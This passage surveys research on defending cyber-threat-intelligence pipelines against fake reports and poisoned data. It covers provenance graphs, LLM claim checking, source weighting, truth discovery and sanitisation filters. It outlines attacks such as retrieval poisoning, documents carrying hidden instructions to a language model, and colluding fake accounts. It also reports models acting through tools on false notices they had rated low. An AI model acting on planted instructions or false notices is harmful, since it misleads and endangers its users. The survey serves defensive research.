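A defender can instead record where a claim came from and leave the judgement for later. *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs* (Mitra, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) describes software that extracts claims such as "this malware uses that tool" from a report and stores them in a knowledge graph with the report's web address, publisher, author, country, date and type. In the paper's example, a tweet recommends updating Adobe Acrobat to remove a threat, but Adobe's own security bulletin contradicts it. A user can see from the stored provenance which claim came from Adobe.

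They also calculate a provenance score, which is harder to defend. Part of it comes from preset values for the type of report. A security organisation's formal write-up of an attack gets 0.7 and a blog gets 0.3, which they say they based on a comparison of their available data. This part of the score therefore favours the formal write-up even when the blogger was more careful.

The rest of the score depends on how often the names involved, such as the author or the publisher, appear in the graph. Mitra and colleagues convert these counts into weights with the softmax function, which exaggerates differences. If they apply it directly to the counts, two authors with equal counts get half the weight each, but an author with two more mentions than the other gets 88 per cent. Frequent mentions indicate reliability only if the people who publish often are also honest, and an attacker could raise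 the score by publishing more.

Mitra and colleagues demonstrated the graph with queries. For example, they asked which malware appeared in formal write-ups and got back "Dark Caracal" and "Pegasus". They inserted no fake reports, so they did not measure a detection rate. Their system is more convincing as a repair tool, because an operator can find and delete everything that came from an account that turns out to be malicious.

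Dasgupta, Piplai and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph Improvement with Graph Neural Networks*, scored the claims themselves. They trained a neural network to score each claim between 0 and 1, using correct claims and copies corrupted by randomly swapping one item for another, such as "Windows" for "Android OS". A random swap often fits badly with the rest of the knowledge graph, whereas an attacker would choose one that fits well. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge this and put "fake but plausible" intelligence outside the scope of their paper.

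### Checking claims against stored reports

Language models have made it practical to compare a report's claims with what other reports have already established. In *KGV* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a language model first extracts the main points of a new report (who attacked, how and when). It breaks these into small claims, because evidence for half of a sentence can otherwise make the whole sentence seem supported. It then searches a graph of verified reports for related facts and decides whether they support each claim. Each point in the graph is a paragraph, and the system links paragraphs that are adjacent, share keywords or have very similar content.

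To test the system, the researchers made a dataset called CTI-200. Each of its 200 groups holds one report to check and four verified reports about the same hacking organisation. In a later version of the paper, the system reached an F1 of 0.981. GPT-4 on its own scored 0.924, and the system without its graph scored 0.918.

GPT-4 achieved its score without access to verified reports. It may have recognised the real attacks from its training data, or detected something odd in the writing of the false reports, which a language model had generated and people had then checked and edited. Neither would help much with a flaw that nobody has described before.

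The graph has a similar limit. It can expose a report that contradicts what is already known about a hacking organisation, but a missing match is weak evidence that a report is fake, since genuine early warnings have no match either. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues say they removed the false samples so that the stored knowledge would be correct. The test therefore starts with a clean trusted set and does not show what happens when an attacker gets a false report into it.

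Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), at the same university, extended the idea in *LRCTI*, which lets the language model search again if the evidence is irrelevant or insufficient, or if its confidence is low. Three rounds of searching worked best, and further rounds left the results unchanged or slightly worse. On CTI-200, the system accepted 83 per cent of the credible reports and rejected 96.5 per cent of the others. On the 1,000 posts from the Reddit example, those rates would let through about 658 good posts and 7 bad ones, compared with 548 and 55 for Khurana and colleagues.

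The results do not justify expecting that improvement in use, because the two teams tested on different material and Reddit posts rarely come with a library of related reports. The evidence store includes Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, although the researchers say they checked their material by hand. They did not test the system against an attacker who knows how it searches and plants supporting pages for it to find.

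The published figures also contain contradictions. Wu and colleagues describe 800 of the 1,000 reports in CTI-200 as fully verified, while Tang and colleagues count 453 of the 1,000 as not credible. Both teams report an F1 of 0.817 for the same rival system, with a precision of 0.791 and a recall of 0.740, which is impossible because F1 always lies between precision and recall. Evidence does seem to help, since performance dropped when either team removed the search, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

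Retrieved evidence may also help people judge claims. Tang and colleagues gave eight students 40 claims, with three minutes to judge each from the evidence supplied. The students agreed with the system's verdict 82 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent when the evidence came from an older system. This result is only suggestive with so few students, and their agreement is useful only when the system's verdict is correct.

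### Language models as judges

An operator could skip the evidence store and ask a language model how credible a post seems. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tried this on news, giving four models only the text of each article. GPT-5.2 labelled 21 per cent of genuine entertainment stories and 12 per cent of genuine hard news stories as fake. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 17.5 and 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors on either type of news.

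A filter must catch fake stories as well as avoid rejecting genuine ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught only 51 per cent of 347 fake entertainment stories and rejected more than a sixth of the genuine ones. Lai does not report the share of fakes that the other three models caught, so the two that rarely called genuine stories fake may have been accurate or may simply have labelled most stories genuine.

The verdicts were also unstable. When Lai resubmitted the 249 genuine entertainment stories that DeepSeek had labelled fake, using the setting meant to minimise randomness, the verdict changed for 38 per cent of them. An attacker who can post the same false report several times may therefore get several chances to have it accepted as genuine. A defender could run the model repeatedly on each post and take the majority verdict, but this would require several times as many queries.

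The stories differ from threat reports, but the bias against a genre could also affect how models judge those reports. Much early news of software flaws comes from individuals who write informally, and a model that associates truth with the style of an official bulletin would reject their reports first. In Lai's test, making the style more formal did not reliably reduce errors. After another model rewrote 50 genuine entertainment stories as hard news, GPT-5.2 called 32 per cent of them fake, up from 22 per cent.

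*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three language models on 350 full-length threat reports and found them inconsistent and overconfident. Further training and worked examples only partly helped. Overconfidence is a problem for any defence that turns a model's stated confidence into a weight. Tang and colleagues tried to correct for it by multiplying every confidence value by 0.7 and searching again if the result was below 0.5. Under this rule, a verdict stands once the model's stated confidence reaches about 71 per cent, so a model whose stated confidence is always 90 per cent never searches again.

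### Sources, repetition and the "cannot be judged" grade

Models also respond to a claim's stated source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (*Whose Facts Win?*, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. They first measured which fact a model preferred with no source named, then attributed each fact to a source and measured how much the preference changed. On the whole, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

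This resembles the A to E scale, but it lacks the reporting history that the scale depends on. Every source in the experiment was fictional, and the models favoured one agency simply because its name sounded official. An attacker can invent such a name too. Follower counts are little better as evidence if followers can be bought.

Repetition could overturn even this preference, leading the models to favour a claim repeated by less credible sources over one from a more credible source. Samet had raised the same problem about grade 1, and an attacker with many accounts could exploit it. Schuster and colleagues then trained models to resist repetition, which cut the effect by up to 79 per cent while preserving at least 72.5 per cent of the original preference for credible sources. Both figures come from their own test format, and an attacker who varies the wording of each copy may have more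 success.

The researchers also let the models answer that a question could not be settled. Most models usually picked a side, although nothing in the material showed which fact was right. The average probability of abstaining was under 3 per cent for several models, while Qwen2.5-32B abstained far more often. An officer in the same position would have used grade 6. A model that rarely abstains will give definite scores even to posts about which nothing is yet known.

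### When a low score changes nothing

Credibility ratings protect a system only if they affect what it does. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first asked models to rate texts from 1 to 7. Among archived claims, credible news averaged more than two points higher than claims that fact-checkers had found false. Freshly generated texts scored only 0.4 to 0.6 points below genuine information. The researchers checked 150 of the generated texts and found that most were true and none was verifiably false. The models therefore had good reason to rate these texts highly, and the small gap doesn't show that they failed to spot machine-written falsehoods.

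The more useful experiment tested whether models would act on false information. The researchers wrote 196 false notices, for instance about payments, passwords or changed schedules, and gave five models simulated tools for acting on them. Each model rated a notice and was then asked to act on it. Even when a model had rated the notice 3 or lower, it complied in 27 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Leaving out the rating step raised the rate of harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, so asking for a rating gives some protection by itself.

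This is a reason not to have one language model in an OSINT pipeline both rate a post and decide what to do with it. A short script that withholds every post rated 3 or lower would at least apply the rating every time.

Making the model itself more cautious has the same drawback as the Reddit filter. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini-3.6-Flash in advance about misleading notices, the share of false notices it acted on fell from 29 to 7 per cent, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out also fell, from 89 to 48 per cent.

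## Experiments that weight or remove whole sources

One false post among thousands changes a classifier too little to measure, but all the posts from one dishonest account may have a measurable effect when a defender tests them together. Several defences therefore judge whole sources. Some remove any source that makes the classifier worse. Others give less weight to sources whose data differs from a small trusted set of checked examples, or to sources that disagree with the rest. Researchers have tried these methods on spam, product reviews, images and artificial data, but apparently not on threat-intelligence posts, so the exact figures may not carry over to OSINT.

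### Testing one message at a time

The idea of judging data by its effect on the classifier goes back to *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008), which introduced both the attack that filled spam with ordinary words and a defence called Reject on Negative Impact. For each new message, the defence drew 20 messages at random from the existing mail for training and 50 more for checking. It trained the filter on the 20, trained it again on the 20 plus the new message, and counted the extra mistakes on the 50. It rejected the message if the extra mistakes, averaged over five such draws, were too many. The new message made up about 5 per cent of this small training set, so its effect was far easier to see than in a full mailbox.

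In a small trial with 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the attack, the test caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the filter's correct decisions on legitimate mail by an average of at least 6.8, compared with 4.4 for the most harmful ordinary spam. The attack messages were unusually easy to catch because some contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. A single tweet could not do nearly as much damage, so it would be hard to tell a poisoned tweet from a legitimate one with this test.

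The test failed against a targeted attack. The attackers sent spam containing words they expected in one future email, such as a rival company's bid for a contract, so that the filter would block that email. The harm may not show up on past mail, and the test could not tell these messages from ordinary spam. Posts planted to hide warnings about one product would cause the same problem in OSINT, unless the check set contained enough posts about that product.

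### Removing a source that makes the classifier worse

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, ran the same kind of test on everything from one source at once. They mainly had networks of sensors in mind, but they also mention Twitter accounts. Their procedure is:

1. Group the untrusted data by source.
2. Train one classifier on all of it, and another on all of it except one source's items.
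3. Compare the two on the trusted set. If the classifier trained without the source is more accurate, discard that source for good.
4. Repeat with the next source, using whatever data remains.

Grouping makes the effect of poison easier to see and requires fewer comparisons. For SYNAPSE's training set, an operator would need about 80, one for each account, instead of 3,705, one for each tweet.

The researchers tried the procedure on artificial data points, each with two features and belonging to one of two classes. The attacker took honest points, swapped their labels and moved them towards the other class. When 200 of the 1,000 training points were poisoned, accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. The defence helped only when the trusted set held at least 120 points. With about 280, it did almost as well as removing exactly the poisoned points.

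The rule has no margin for error, which may explain why it needs so many trusted points. With 120 trusted points, one that the two classifiers label differently changes the accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which is enough to discard an honest source.

On images of handwritten digits, 90 trusted images were enough for the defence to help, and with 150 it worked almost perfectly. But the training set it protected held only 120 images, 20 of them poisoned. Anyone with 150 trusted images could have trained on those instead, and Baracaldo and colleagues did not compare the defence with that option.

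They also varied the share of dishonest sources. The table gives accuracy on the artificial data when each source supplied 50 points. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. "Testing single items" is an improved version of Reject on Negative Impact.

| Dishonest sources | No defence | Testing single items | Testing whole sources | Removing exactly the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
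| 20% | 62.1 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| 40% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 73.8 | 92.7 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| 60% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 72.8 | 92.4 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

When a tenth of the sources were dishonest, testing whole sources did worse than no defence (83.4 against 85.8 per cent), most likely because it threw out honest sources. Testing single items did better at that share. An operator who follows a list of hand-picked accounts would probably face a similarly low share of dishonest sources most of the time, so this result matters more for OSINT than the large gains further down the table.

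The paper's text and table seem to conflict on what happens when half the sources are dishonest. According to the text, neither method could improve accuracy when 50 per cent or more of the sources were dishonest. But in the table, testing whole sources raises accuracy at that level from 50 per cent to 67, 83 and 72 per cent when each source supplies 10, 50 and 70 data points respectively. The text describes a separate run with 100 data points per source, so both statements could be true, but it would be strange for a defence that still helps at 70 to stop helping at 100. The 83 per cent result is also odd, because it is more than ten percentage points above the results on either side of it. With 70 per cent of sources dishonest, accuracy in the three settings was only 50, 56 and 60 per cent, so the defence seems to fail eventually.

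Every dishonest source in these experiments sent only poisoned data, which is the easiest case for a test that judges whole sources. Somebody who takes over a respected account would keep publishing its usual posts and add a few false ones, so discarding the account would deprive the classifier of a lot of good data.

### Doing without a trusted set

Checking even 120 posts by hand takes time, so Baracaldo and colleagues also designed a version that uses only untrusted data. It randomly splits each source's items into a training half and an evaluation half. To test a source, it trains classifiers with and without that source's training half and compares them on the other sources' evaluation items.

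Leaving the source's own items out of the evaluation is essential, as a small simulation showed. It mixed 200 honest points with 30 poisoned ones from a single source. When the evaluation included the poisoned points, removing the source from training appeared to lower accuracy from 82 to 78 per cent, because the corrected classifier's labels no longer matched the poisoned ones. This result would have led to keeping the bad source. When the evaluation excluded the poisoned points, removing the source raised accuracy from 82 to 93 per cent.

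This works only if the dishonest source acts alone. If two accounts publish the same lies, evaluation items from one will make the other look reliable. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to future work.

Even with a perfect trusted set, removing one source at a time can miss poison that two sources share. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised classifier flexible enough to fit both the honest data and the poison. If two sources hold the same poison, a classifier retrained without one of them still learns it from the other and makes the same mistakes. Anyone comparing it with the original classifier would see no difference and clear both sources. An attacker can therefore defeat the test with a second account, which usually takes little effort to open.

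Rose and colleagues propose starting from a known mistake instead. Their method, UTrace, measures whether learning from each training item would push the classifier towards that mistake. It then scores each source by averaging the scores of its most suspicious items. An item's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it exist, so spreading the poison over several sources does much less to hide it. In a test on film reviews where attackers used a style of writing as a backdoor trigger, UTrace identified 81 per cent of the malicious sources, compared with 5 per cent for a method that approximates the effect of removing each source in turn.

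UTrace did much worse when the poisoned items carried correct labels, as they usually would in OSINT. In two such attacks on image classifiers, four of the ten sources were malicious, and UTrace flagged almost none of them at a threshold strict enough to leave nearly all innocent sources unflagged. Its ranking could still have helped an investigator, since the top-ranked source was always malicious in one of the two attacks. But an operator has to notice a mistake before tracing it, and can easily overlook a warning that the classifier wrongly discarded.

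### Weighting sources by their distance from a trusted set

Removing a source that is merely less useful than others discards data that could still help. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) gives each source a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1. A source's items count in training in proportion to its weight.

To set the weights, they first measure how far each source is from the trusted set. Take any classifier of the type in use and find its error rate on the source and on the trusted set. The *discrepancy* is the largest gap between the two error rates that any such classifier can produce:

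d = max over all classifiers h of | error of h on the source − error of h on the trusted set |.

If a classifier errs on 5 per cent of the trusted posts and 60 per cent of an account's posts, the account's discrepancy is at least 0.55, which means that the account labels similar posts very differently or writes about very different things. With two classes, one can find the largest gap in error rates without trying every classifier by flipping all the source's labels, merging the source with the trusted set and training on the result. A classifier that does well on the merged data agrees with the trusted labels and disagrees with the source's original labels, which produces a large gap.

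The weights a₁, a₂ and so on are the ones that make the following sum as small as possible:

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + λ √(a₁²/m₁ + a₂²/m₂ + …),

where d₁ is the discrepancy of source 1, m₁ is its number of items, and λ is a setting that the operator chooses. Konstantinov and Lampert took both parts from an upper limit that they proved on the classifier's error. The first part grows when a distant source has a large weight. The second grows when the weight rests on too few items. If λ is very large, every source counts in proportion to how much it posts, as if nobody had weighted anything. If λ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the source most like the trusted set. Konstantinov and Lampert chose λ by testing which value worked best on the trusted data.

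### An example with three sources

Suppose accounts A, B and C have each supplied 100 posts, λ is 1, and the discrepancies are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60. Putting all the weight on A gives a sum of 0.150, with 0.05 from A's discrepancy and 0.10 from the λ term. Equal weights give 0.308, mostly because of C. The smallest possible sum is 0.141, with weights of 0.69 for A, 0.31 for B and 0 for C, which contradicts the trusted set so badly that it has no influence on the classifier.

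Now suppose that C publishes 94 accurate posts that resemble the trusted set and 6 lies about one product. Six posts in a hundred can change any classifier's error rate by at most 0.06, so apart from chance variation, C's discrepancy is at most 0.06. The second column of weights shows C's weight in this case. The last column shows its weight if it publishes 1,000 posts with the same proportion of lies.

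| Account | Weight if C scores 0.60 | Weight if C scores 0.06 | Weight if C scores 0.06 and posts 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

With 100 posts, C gets more than twice the weight of B, which is entirely honest but perhaps covers unusual products. The six lies make up 2 per cent of the 300 posts, but the defence raises their share of the influence to about 2.4 per cent. If few other posts mention the product, that may be enough to change how the classifier treats it.

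The last column shows that C can gain weight just by posting more, because a source's weight depends on its number of items as well as its discrepancy. This makes sense for honest sources, since more data gives a better estimate. But an attacker can keep copying accurate news to gain weight, and the formula sets no upper limit on the weight of any one account.

### Reviews and corrupted images

Konstantinov and Lampert tested the weighting on the task of telling positive from negative reviews of 957 Amazon products. For each product, they used 100 of its own reviews as the trusted set and 100 reviews of each of the other products as the untrusted sources, then tested the classifier on 500 more of the product's own reviews.

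| Training method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Weighted sources | 0.289 |
| Trusted set only | 0.301 |
| All data, unweighted | 0.312 |
| A separate model for each source, combined by medians | 0.325 to 0.329 |

On 500 reviews, the weighted classifier made about six fewer mistakes than one trained on the trusted set alone. The gain is small but real, since the averages are precise to about 0.002. Training on all the reviews without weights was worse than using the trusted set alone. However, none of the sources in this test were deliberately deceptive. The bad sources were reviews of dissimilar products, such as USB drives when the target was a book, so the result shows that the method can ignore irrelevant data.

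They did test deliberate corruption, but on images. They divided photographs of animals into one trusted group of 500 and 59 untrusted groups of 500, and corrupted some of the untrusted groups in six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the pictures. The weighting almost never did significantly worse than any alternative, even when most groups were corrupt. With all 59 corrupted, it did about as well as training on the trusted group alone, which is the best result that could be expected. This goes well beyond what the removal test achieved at 70 per cent. But a group with shuffled labels is easy to recognise, and none of the six corruptions imitated an account that lies rarely and about one subject.

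The method would also need adapting to work on tweets. Konstantinov and Lampert represented each review by only 25 numbers, whereas SYNAPSE uses 3,000 for each tweet. Its 3,705 training tweets would average about 46 for each of 80 accounts. With so many numbers and so few tweets, a simple linear classifier can usually fit any labels, including labels that are right for the trusted set and wrong for everything from one account. Every account, honest or not, would then have a discrepancy close to 1, and the formula would weight accounts only by how much they post. An operator would have to compress the text first, and might lose the details that distinguish a planted post from a real one.

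### Truth discovery

Truth discovery methods use no trusted set and instead weight sources by how well they agree with one another. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the common procedure, which starts by giving all sources equal weight. It then estimates the answer to each question by a weighted vote or average, raises the weight of sources that were close to the estimates, lowers the weight of the others, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

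One well-known version, called CRH, sets the weight of each source to

w = log(D_all / D_source),

where D_source is the total distance between the source's answers and the current estimates, and D_all is that distance added up over all sources. For questions with fixed answers, the distance can simply be the number of answers that differ from the estimate.

Li and colleagues illustrate the general idea with three sources that disagree about where six politicians were born:

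| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

A majority vote among the sources in the table gives Obama's birthplace as Kenya. According to Li and colleagues, truth discovery can recover the correct answer, Hawaii, even though only source 2 gives it. But applying the CRH rule to the table shows that this result is fragile.

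The vote on Gandhi is a three-way tie. If the program happens to pick Porbandar, the right answer, then sources 1, 2 and 3 have 4, 1 and 2 answers that differ from the estimates, and their weights are 0.56, 1.95 and 1.25. In the next round Hawaii beats Kenya by 1.95 to 1.81 (0.56 + 1.25). If the program picks Mumbai instead, sources 2 and 3 swap weights, Kenya stays in place, and Maryland beats Virginia as Washington's birthplace, also by 1.95 to 1.81. Picking Delhi only delays the choice between the other two by a round. The arbitrary choice about Gandhi therefore determines which source's answers the method ends up accepting on everything else.

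With hundreds of sources and questions, a single tie matters much less, but the example still shows that agreement is only indirect evidence of truth. Li and colleagues point out that a method that starts from equal weights may depend on the majority being right, and they cite a task in which 62 per cent of the true answers came from only one or two of 18 systems. Most methods also assume that a source is equally reliable on every subject, an assumption that an attacker with one target will deliberately violate. A source with only one or two items also provides little evidence of its reliability.

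Li and colleagues found that even a few checked answers can improve the results. This helps in choosing starting weights, but it again requires a trusted set.

### Colluding sources

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, showed how an attacker can manipulate truth discovery. In one of their datasets, 38 workers scored the emotion in 700 short texts from −100 to 100, with ten workers rating each text. Fang and colleagues added four fake workers, about a tenth of the total, and usually had one of them rate each targeted text. The attacker knew all the honest ratings and chose the fake ones to shift the final scores as far as possible.

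Fang and colleagues report a resulting mean squared error of 93.69, which means the scores typically moved by about 10 points (√93.69 ≈ 9.7). That is enough to be useful to an attacker, but far from a complete collapse.

More worryingly, the fakes raised their own weight by giving ratings close to those of the honest workers on some of the targeted texts, where they had little chance of changing the score. They used that weight on the texts where they could do more damage. When fakes made up a fifth of the workers, they ended up with higher weights than the honest ones. A simpler attack, in which every fake always gave the highest honest rating, did less damage.

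An attacker could do much the same in OSINT. A group of accounts could repeat well-known security news accurately, earn high weights by agreeing with other sources, and then report the same false claim about a product that few others cover. The attack would be weaker if the attacker could see only some of the honest data, as Fang and colleagues found, but in OSINT nearly all of that data is public.

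Fang and colleagues also suggest two defences. One sorts the workers by their ratings, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. The other removes the workers with the greatest influence on the result. Both substantially reduced the damage in their tests. But the removal method requires the number of fake workers, which the operator of an OSINT system would have to guess.

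A defender can also look for sources that copy one another. *Data Fusion* (2015) explains that two accurate sources will share many true statements, but two independent sources rarely make the same false one. Shared errors are therefore good evidence of copying, and the method can give copies less weight than independent sources. This is promising against careless attackers who run many accounts. It is much weaker against accounts that share 95 true reports and one lie, especially while nobody yet knows that the lie is false. Li and colleagues also mention Twitter's records of who follows and reposts whom as a clue that doesn't depend on knowing the truth, but accounts that avoid visible contact with each other would not appear connected in those records.

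### Weighting documents for a language model

Researchers have now applied similar ideas to language models that look up documents before answering. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) treats a document's position in the search results as a sign of its reliability. The method asks the language model to answer the question from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The method then finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and gives only that group to the language model for the final answer. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. In the paper's example, documents 1, 2 and 3 agree with each other, and so do 1, 2 and 5, so the method keeps 1, 2 and 3.

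Checking every group is quick for up to about 20 documents. For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw small random samples, favouring documents near the top, and look for contradictions between the resulting answers.

The main tests used documents containing hidden instructions to the language model, and planted false statements reportedly produced similar trends. With ten documents and the model GPT-4o-mini, an undefended system answered 77 per cent of one set of questions correctly. This fell to 49 per cent when the attacker controlled the top document, and to 64 per cent when they controlled the bottom one. With the defence, accuracy was 76 per cent without an attack, 70 per cent with the top document corrupted and 76 per cent with the bottom one corrupted. The defence therefore prevented most of the damage from either attack, and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point when there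 was no attack.

The sampling version did best against attacks far down the list. With 50 documents, it scored 77 per cent both without an attack and with the last document corrupted, but 69 per cent with the top one corrupted. Much of this protection comes from how rarely the method reads the last document. In the researchers' settings, each document is 10 per cent less likely to enter a sample than the one above it, and the method makes 40 draws. The top document makes up about a tenth of the draws, while the fiftieth has only about a 2 per cent chance of being drawn at all.

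All of this depends on attackers finding it hard to reach the top of search rankings. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades fighting people who manipulate rankings, which is fair for the open web. Their formal guarantee, which holds when the attacker controls up to a fifth of the documents, also assumes that the second model usually detects the contradictions.

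An OSINT team that searches its own collection of reports may not have that protection. Many such search systems rank documents by how closely the text matches the question, and an attacker can write text to match. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of a page that repeats the terms of a scientific question and adds misleading text. Such a page can enter the top results and push out genuine evidence. Weighting by rank would then give it more influence than an honest report whose wording matches the question less closely.

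Attackers can also imitate the signs of reliability. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes planted documents that read naturally, present a self-contained chain of evidence and carry signals of authority. According to *ShieldRAG* (2026), false signals of authority can make a document both easier to retrieve and more influential once the model reads it. ShieldRAG's defence also takes a candidate answer from each document, but then runs a new search for evidence about each candidate. That should expose an isolated lie, though an attacker who expects the second search could plant pages for it to find.

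Any method that looks for a consistent majority would have difficulty with news of a new flaw. If a researcher reports a flaw in a product and nine older documents describe the product as safe, the largest consistent group excludes the researcher's report. A false report can also survive the filtering. Before looking for contradictions, Shen and colleagues drop every document from which the language model can only answer "I don't know". When someone asks about a flaw that an attacker has invented, the honest documents may not mention it, and the attacker's page would then be the only one left.

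## Experiments that screen the text itself

An operator who knows nothing about an account can still examine what it posts. In sanitisation, a program scores every training item for how unusual it is, discards the most unusual few per cent, and trains the classifier on the rest. The reasoning is that poison must differ from honest data to change what a classifier learns, so the most harmful items should stand out.

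In OSINT, some of the most valuable genuine items are also unusual. The first report of a flaw in an obscure product contains words that are rare in the classifier's training data. A filter that discards 5 per cent of SYNAPSE's 3,705 training tweets removes about 185 whether or not any are poisoned, and reports of unfamiliar threats will probably be over-represented among those removed.

### Five detectors

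In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five ways of scoring items. For text, all five start by using word counts to represent each item as a point in a space with one dimension per word. The centre of a class is the average of all the points with that label.

| Detector | Items it discards |
|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | Those far from the centre of their own class, in any direction |
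| Slab | Those far from their class centre along the line that joins the two centres |
| Loss | Those that a classifier trained on all the data, poison included, fits badly |
| Low-rank residue | Those that a mixture of the data's main patterns describes badly |
| Nearest neighbours | Those whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away |

The first two detectors catch different posts. Suppose threat posts often contain "exploit" and harmless posts often contain "discount". A post full of "discount" but labelled as a threat lies far along the line between the centres, so the slab detector discards it. A post in Latin may be far from everything but not far along that line, so only the distance detector would discard it.

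The researchers set each of the five detectors to discard 5 per cent of each class, then added poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean data. This was about 124 emails for the Enron collection of 4,137 messages, which the classifier sorts into spam and legitimate mail, and 750 reviews for a collection of 25,000 from the film site IMDB. Whichever detector the defender used, the classifier's error rate on test items rose from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB. One of their three attacks raised the Enron error rate to 13 per cent with only 1 per cent poison, about 41 emails.

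### Why the detectors failed

Anomaly detectors work best on anomalies that arise independently, such as faulty sensor readings. An attacker writes all the poisoned items and can make them look normal by making them similar to one another. Each item then has close neighbours, and the group forms a pattern that the classifier is more likely to fit than a single stray item. This undermines the last three detectors in the table.

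The two detectors that use class centres are harder to fool in this way, because 3 per cent of the data can't move an average very far. But they allow any item within a certain distance, and some items inside that limit do much more damage than others. Koh and colleagues found the distance detector essential, since without it nothing limits how extreme a poisoned item can be. The nearest-neighbour and low-rank detectors added almost no further protection against the first of their attacks.

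Older attacks, which were not designed to evade detectors, failed against the same five detectors. A filter's success against such attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an adaptive attacker.

Discarding tight groups of similar posts would be a poor remedy in OSINT because honest people repeat important news in nearly the same words. An operator could instead keep one post from each group, but a rule that removes only exact repeats misses posts with small changes in wording, and a looser rule starts to merge reports of different flaws.

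The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training settings. Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should hold even then, and in OSINT much of the training data is public anyway. A bigger advantage was that the attacker chose the labels as well as the text, which someone who plants posts on social media usually can't do. The poisoned examples were word counts, which need not correspond to a readable sentence, so a person might have noticed examples that the detectors missed.

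All the classifiers were linear, meaning that they add up a weight for each word. This limitation matters less for SYNAPSE, which also applies a support vector machine to word frequencies and has a training set about the size of Enron's, than for classifiers built on BERT or larger language models, which these experiments did not cover. The results also varied between datasets. The first attack raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from 1 to 8 per cent but had no appreciable effect on images of the digits 1 and 7.

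### A proved limit on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already asked how much damage the worst possible attack could do to a sanitised classifier. They measured damage by the classifier's loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. In their set-up every misclassified item has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is never smaller than the error rate.

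Take any classifier at all. Let *L* be its average loss on the clean data, *W* the largest loss it suffers on any single item that the filter would let through, and ε the amount of poison as a fraction of the clean data. Then the classifier that the defender ends up with has an error rate of at most about

*L* + ε*W*.

Training picks the classifier with the smallest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total can't exceed that of the classifier we started with. Its loss on the clean data is part of its total, so that can't exceed the starting classifier's total either. This limit holds for any starting classifier, so one can search for the one that makes the limit smallest.

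For example, if *L* is 0.05, *W* is 2 and there is 3 per cent poison, the error rate is at most about 11 per cent. If the filter lets through items with a loss of 10, the limit is 35 per cent. The result also assumes that loss on the training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data.

The limits were useful on the two image collections. With a filter that used the true class centres, no attack could raise the error above about 7 per cent for the digits or 10 per cent for the dogs and fish, even with 30 per cent poison. The best attack the researchers found produced an error of 4 per cent.

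Text was much harder to protect. On the IMDB reviews, 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent even with the same ideal filter. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of which have nothing to do with whether a review is favourable. Honest reviews differ so much in these words that the filter has to tolerate large distances, which also lets harmful poison through. The limit on damage for text was also far above what the best attack achieved, so the true worst case could lie anywhere between the two. Threat posts probably have the same problem, since they are full of product names, version numbers and slang.

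A real filter has to estimate the true centres from data that may contain poison. With up to 5 per cent poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still show that the image classifiers were safe. With 30 per cent, the attacker could shift the estimated centres, and the error rose to 40 per cent on the digits and 22 per cent on the dogs and fish. An operator who refits the filter at every retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to do this gradually, because poison that passed earlier filters helps to define what the next one accepts as normal.

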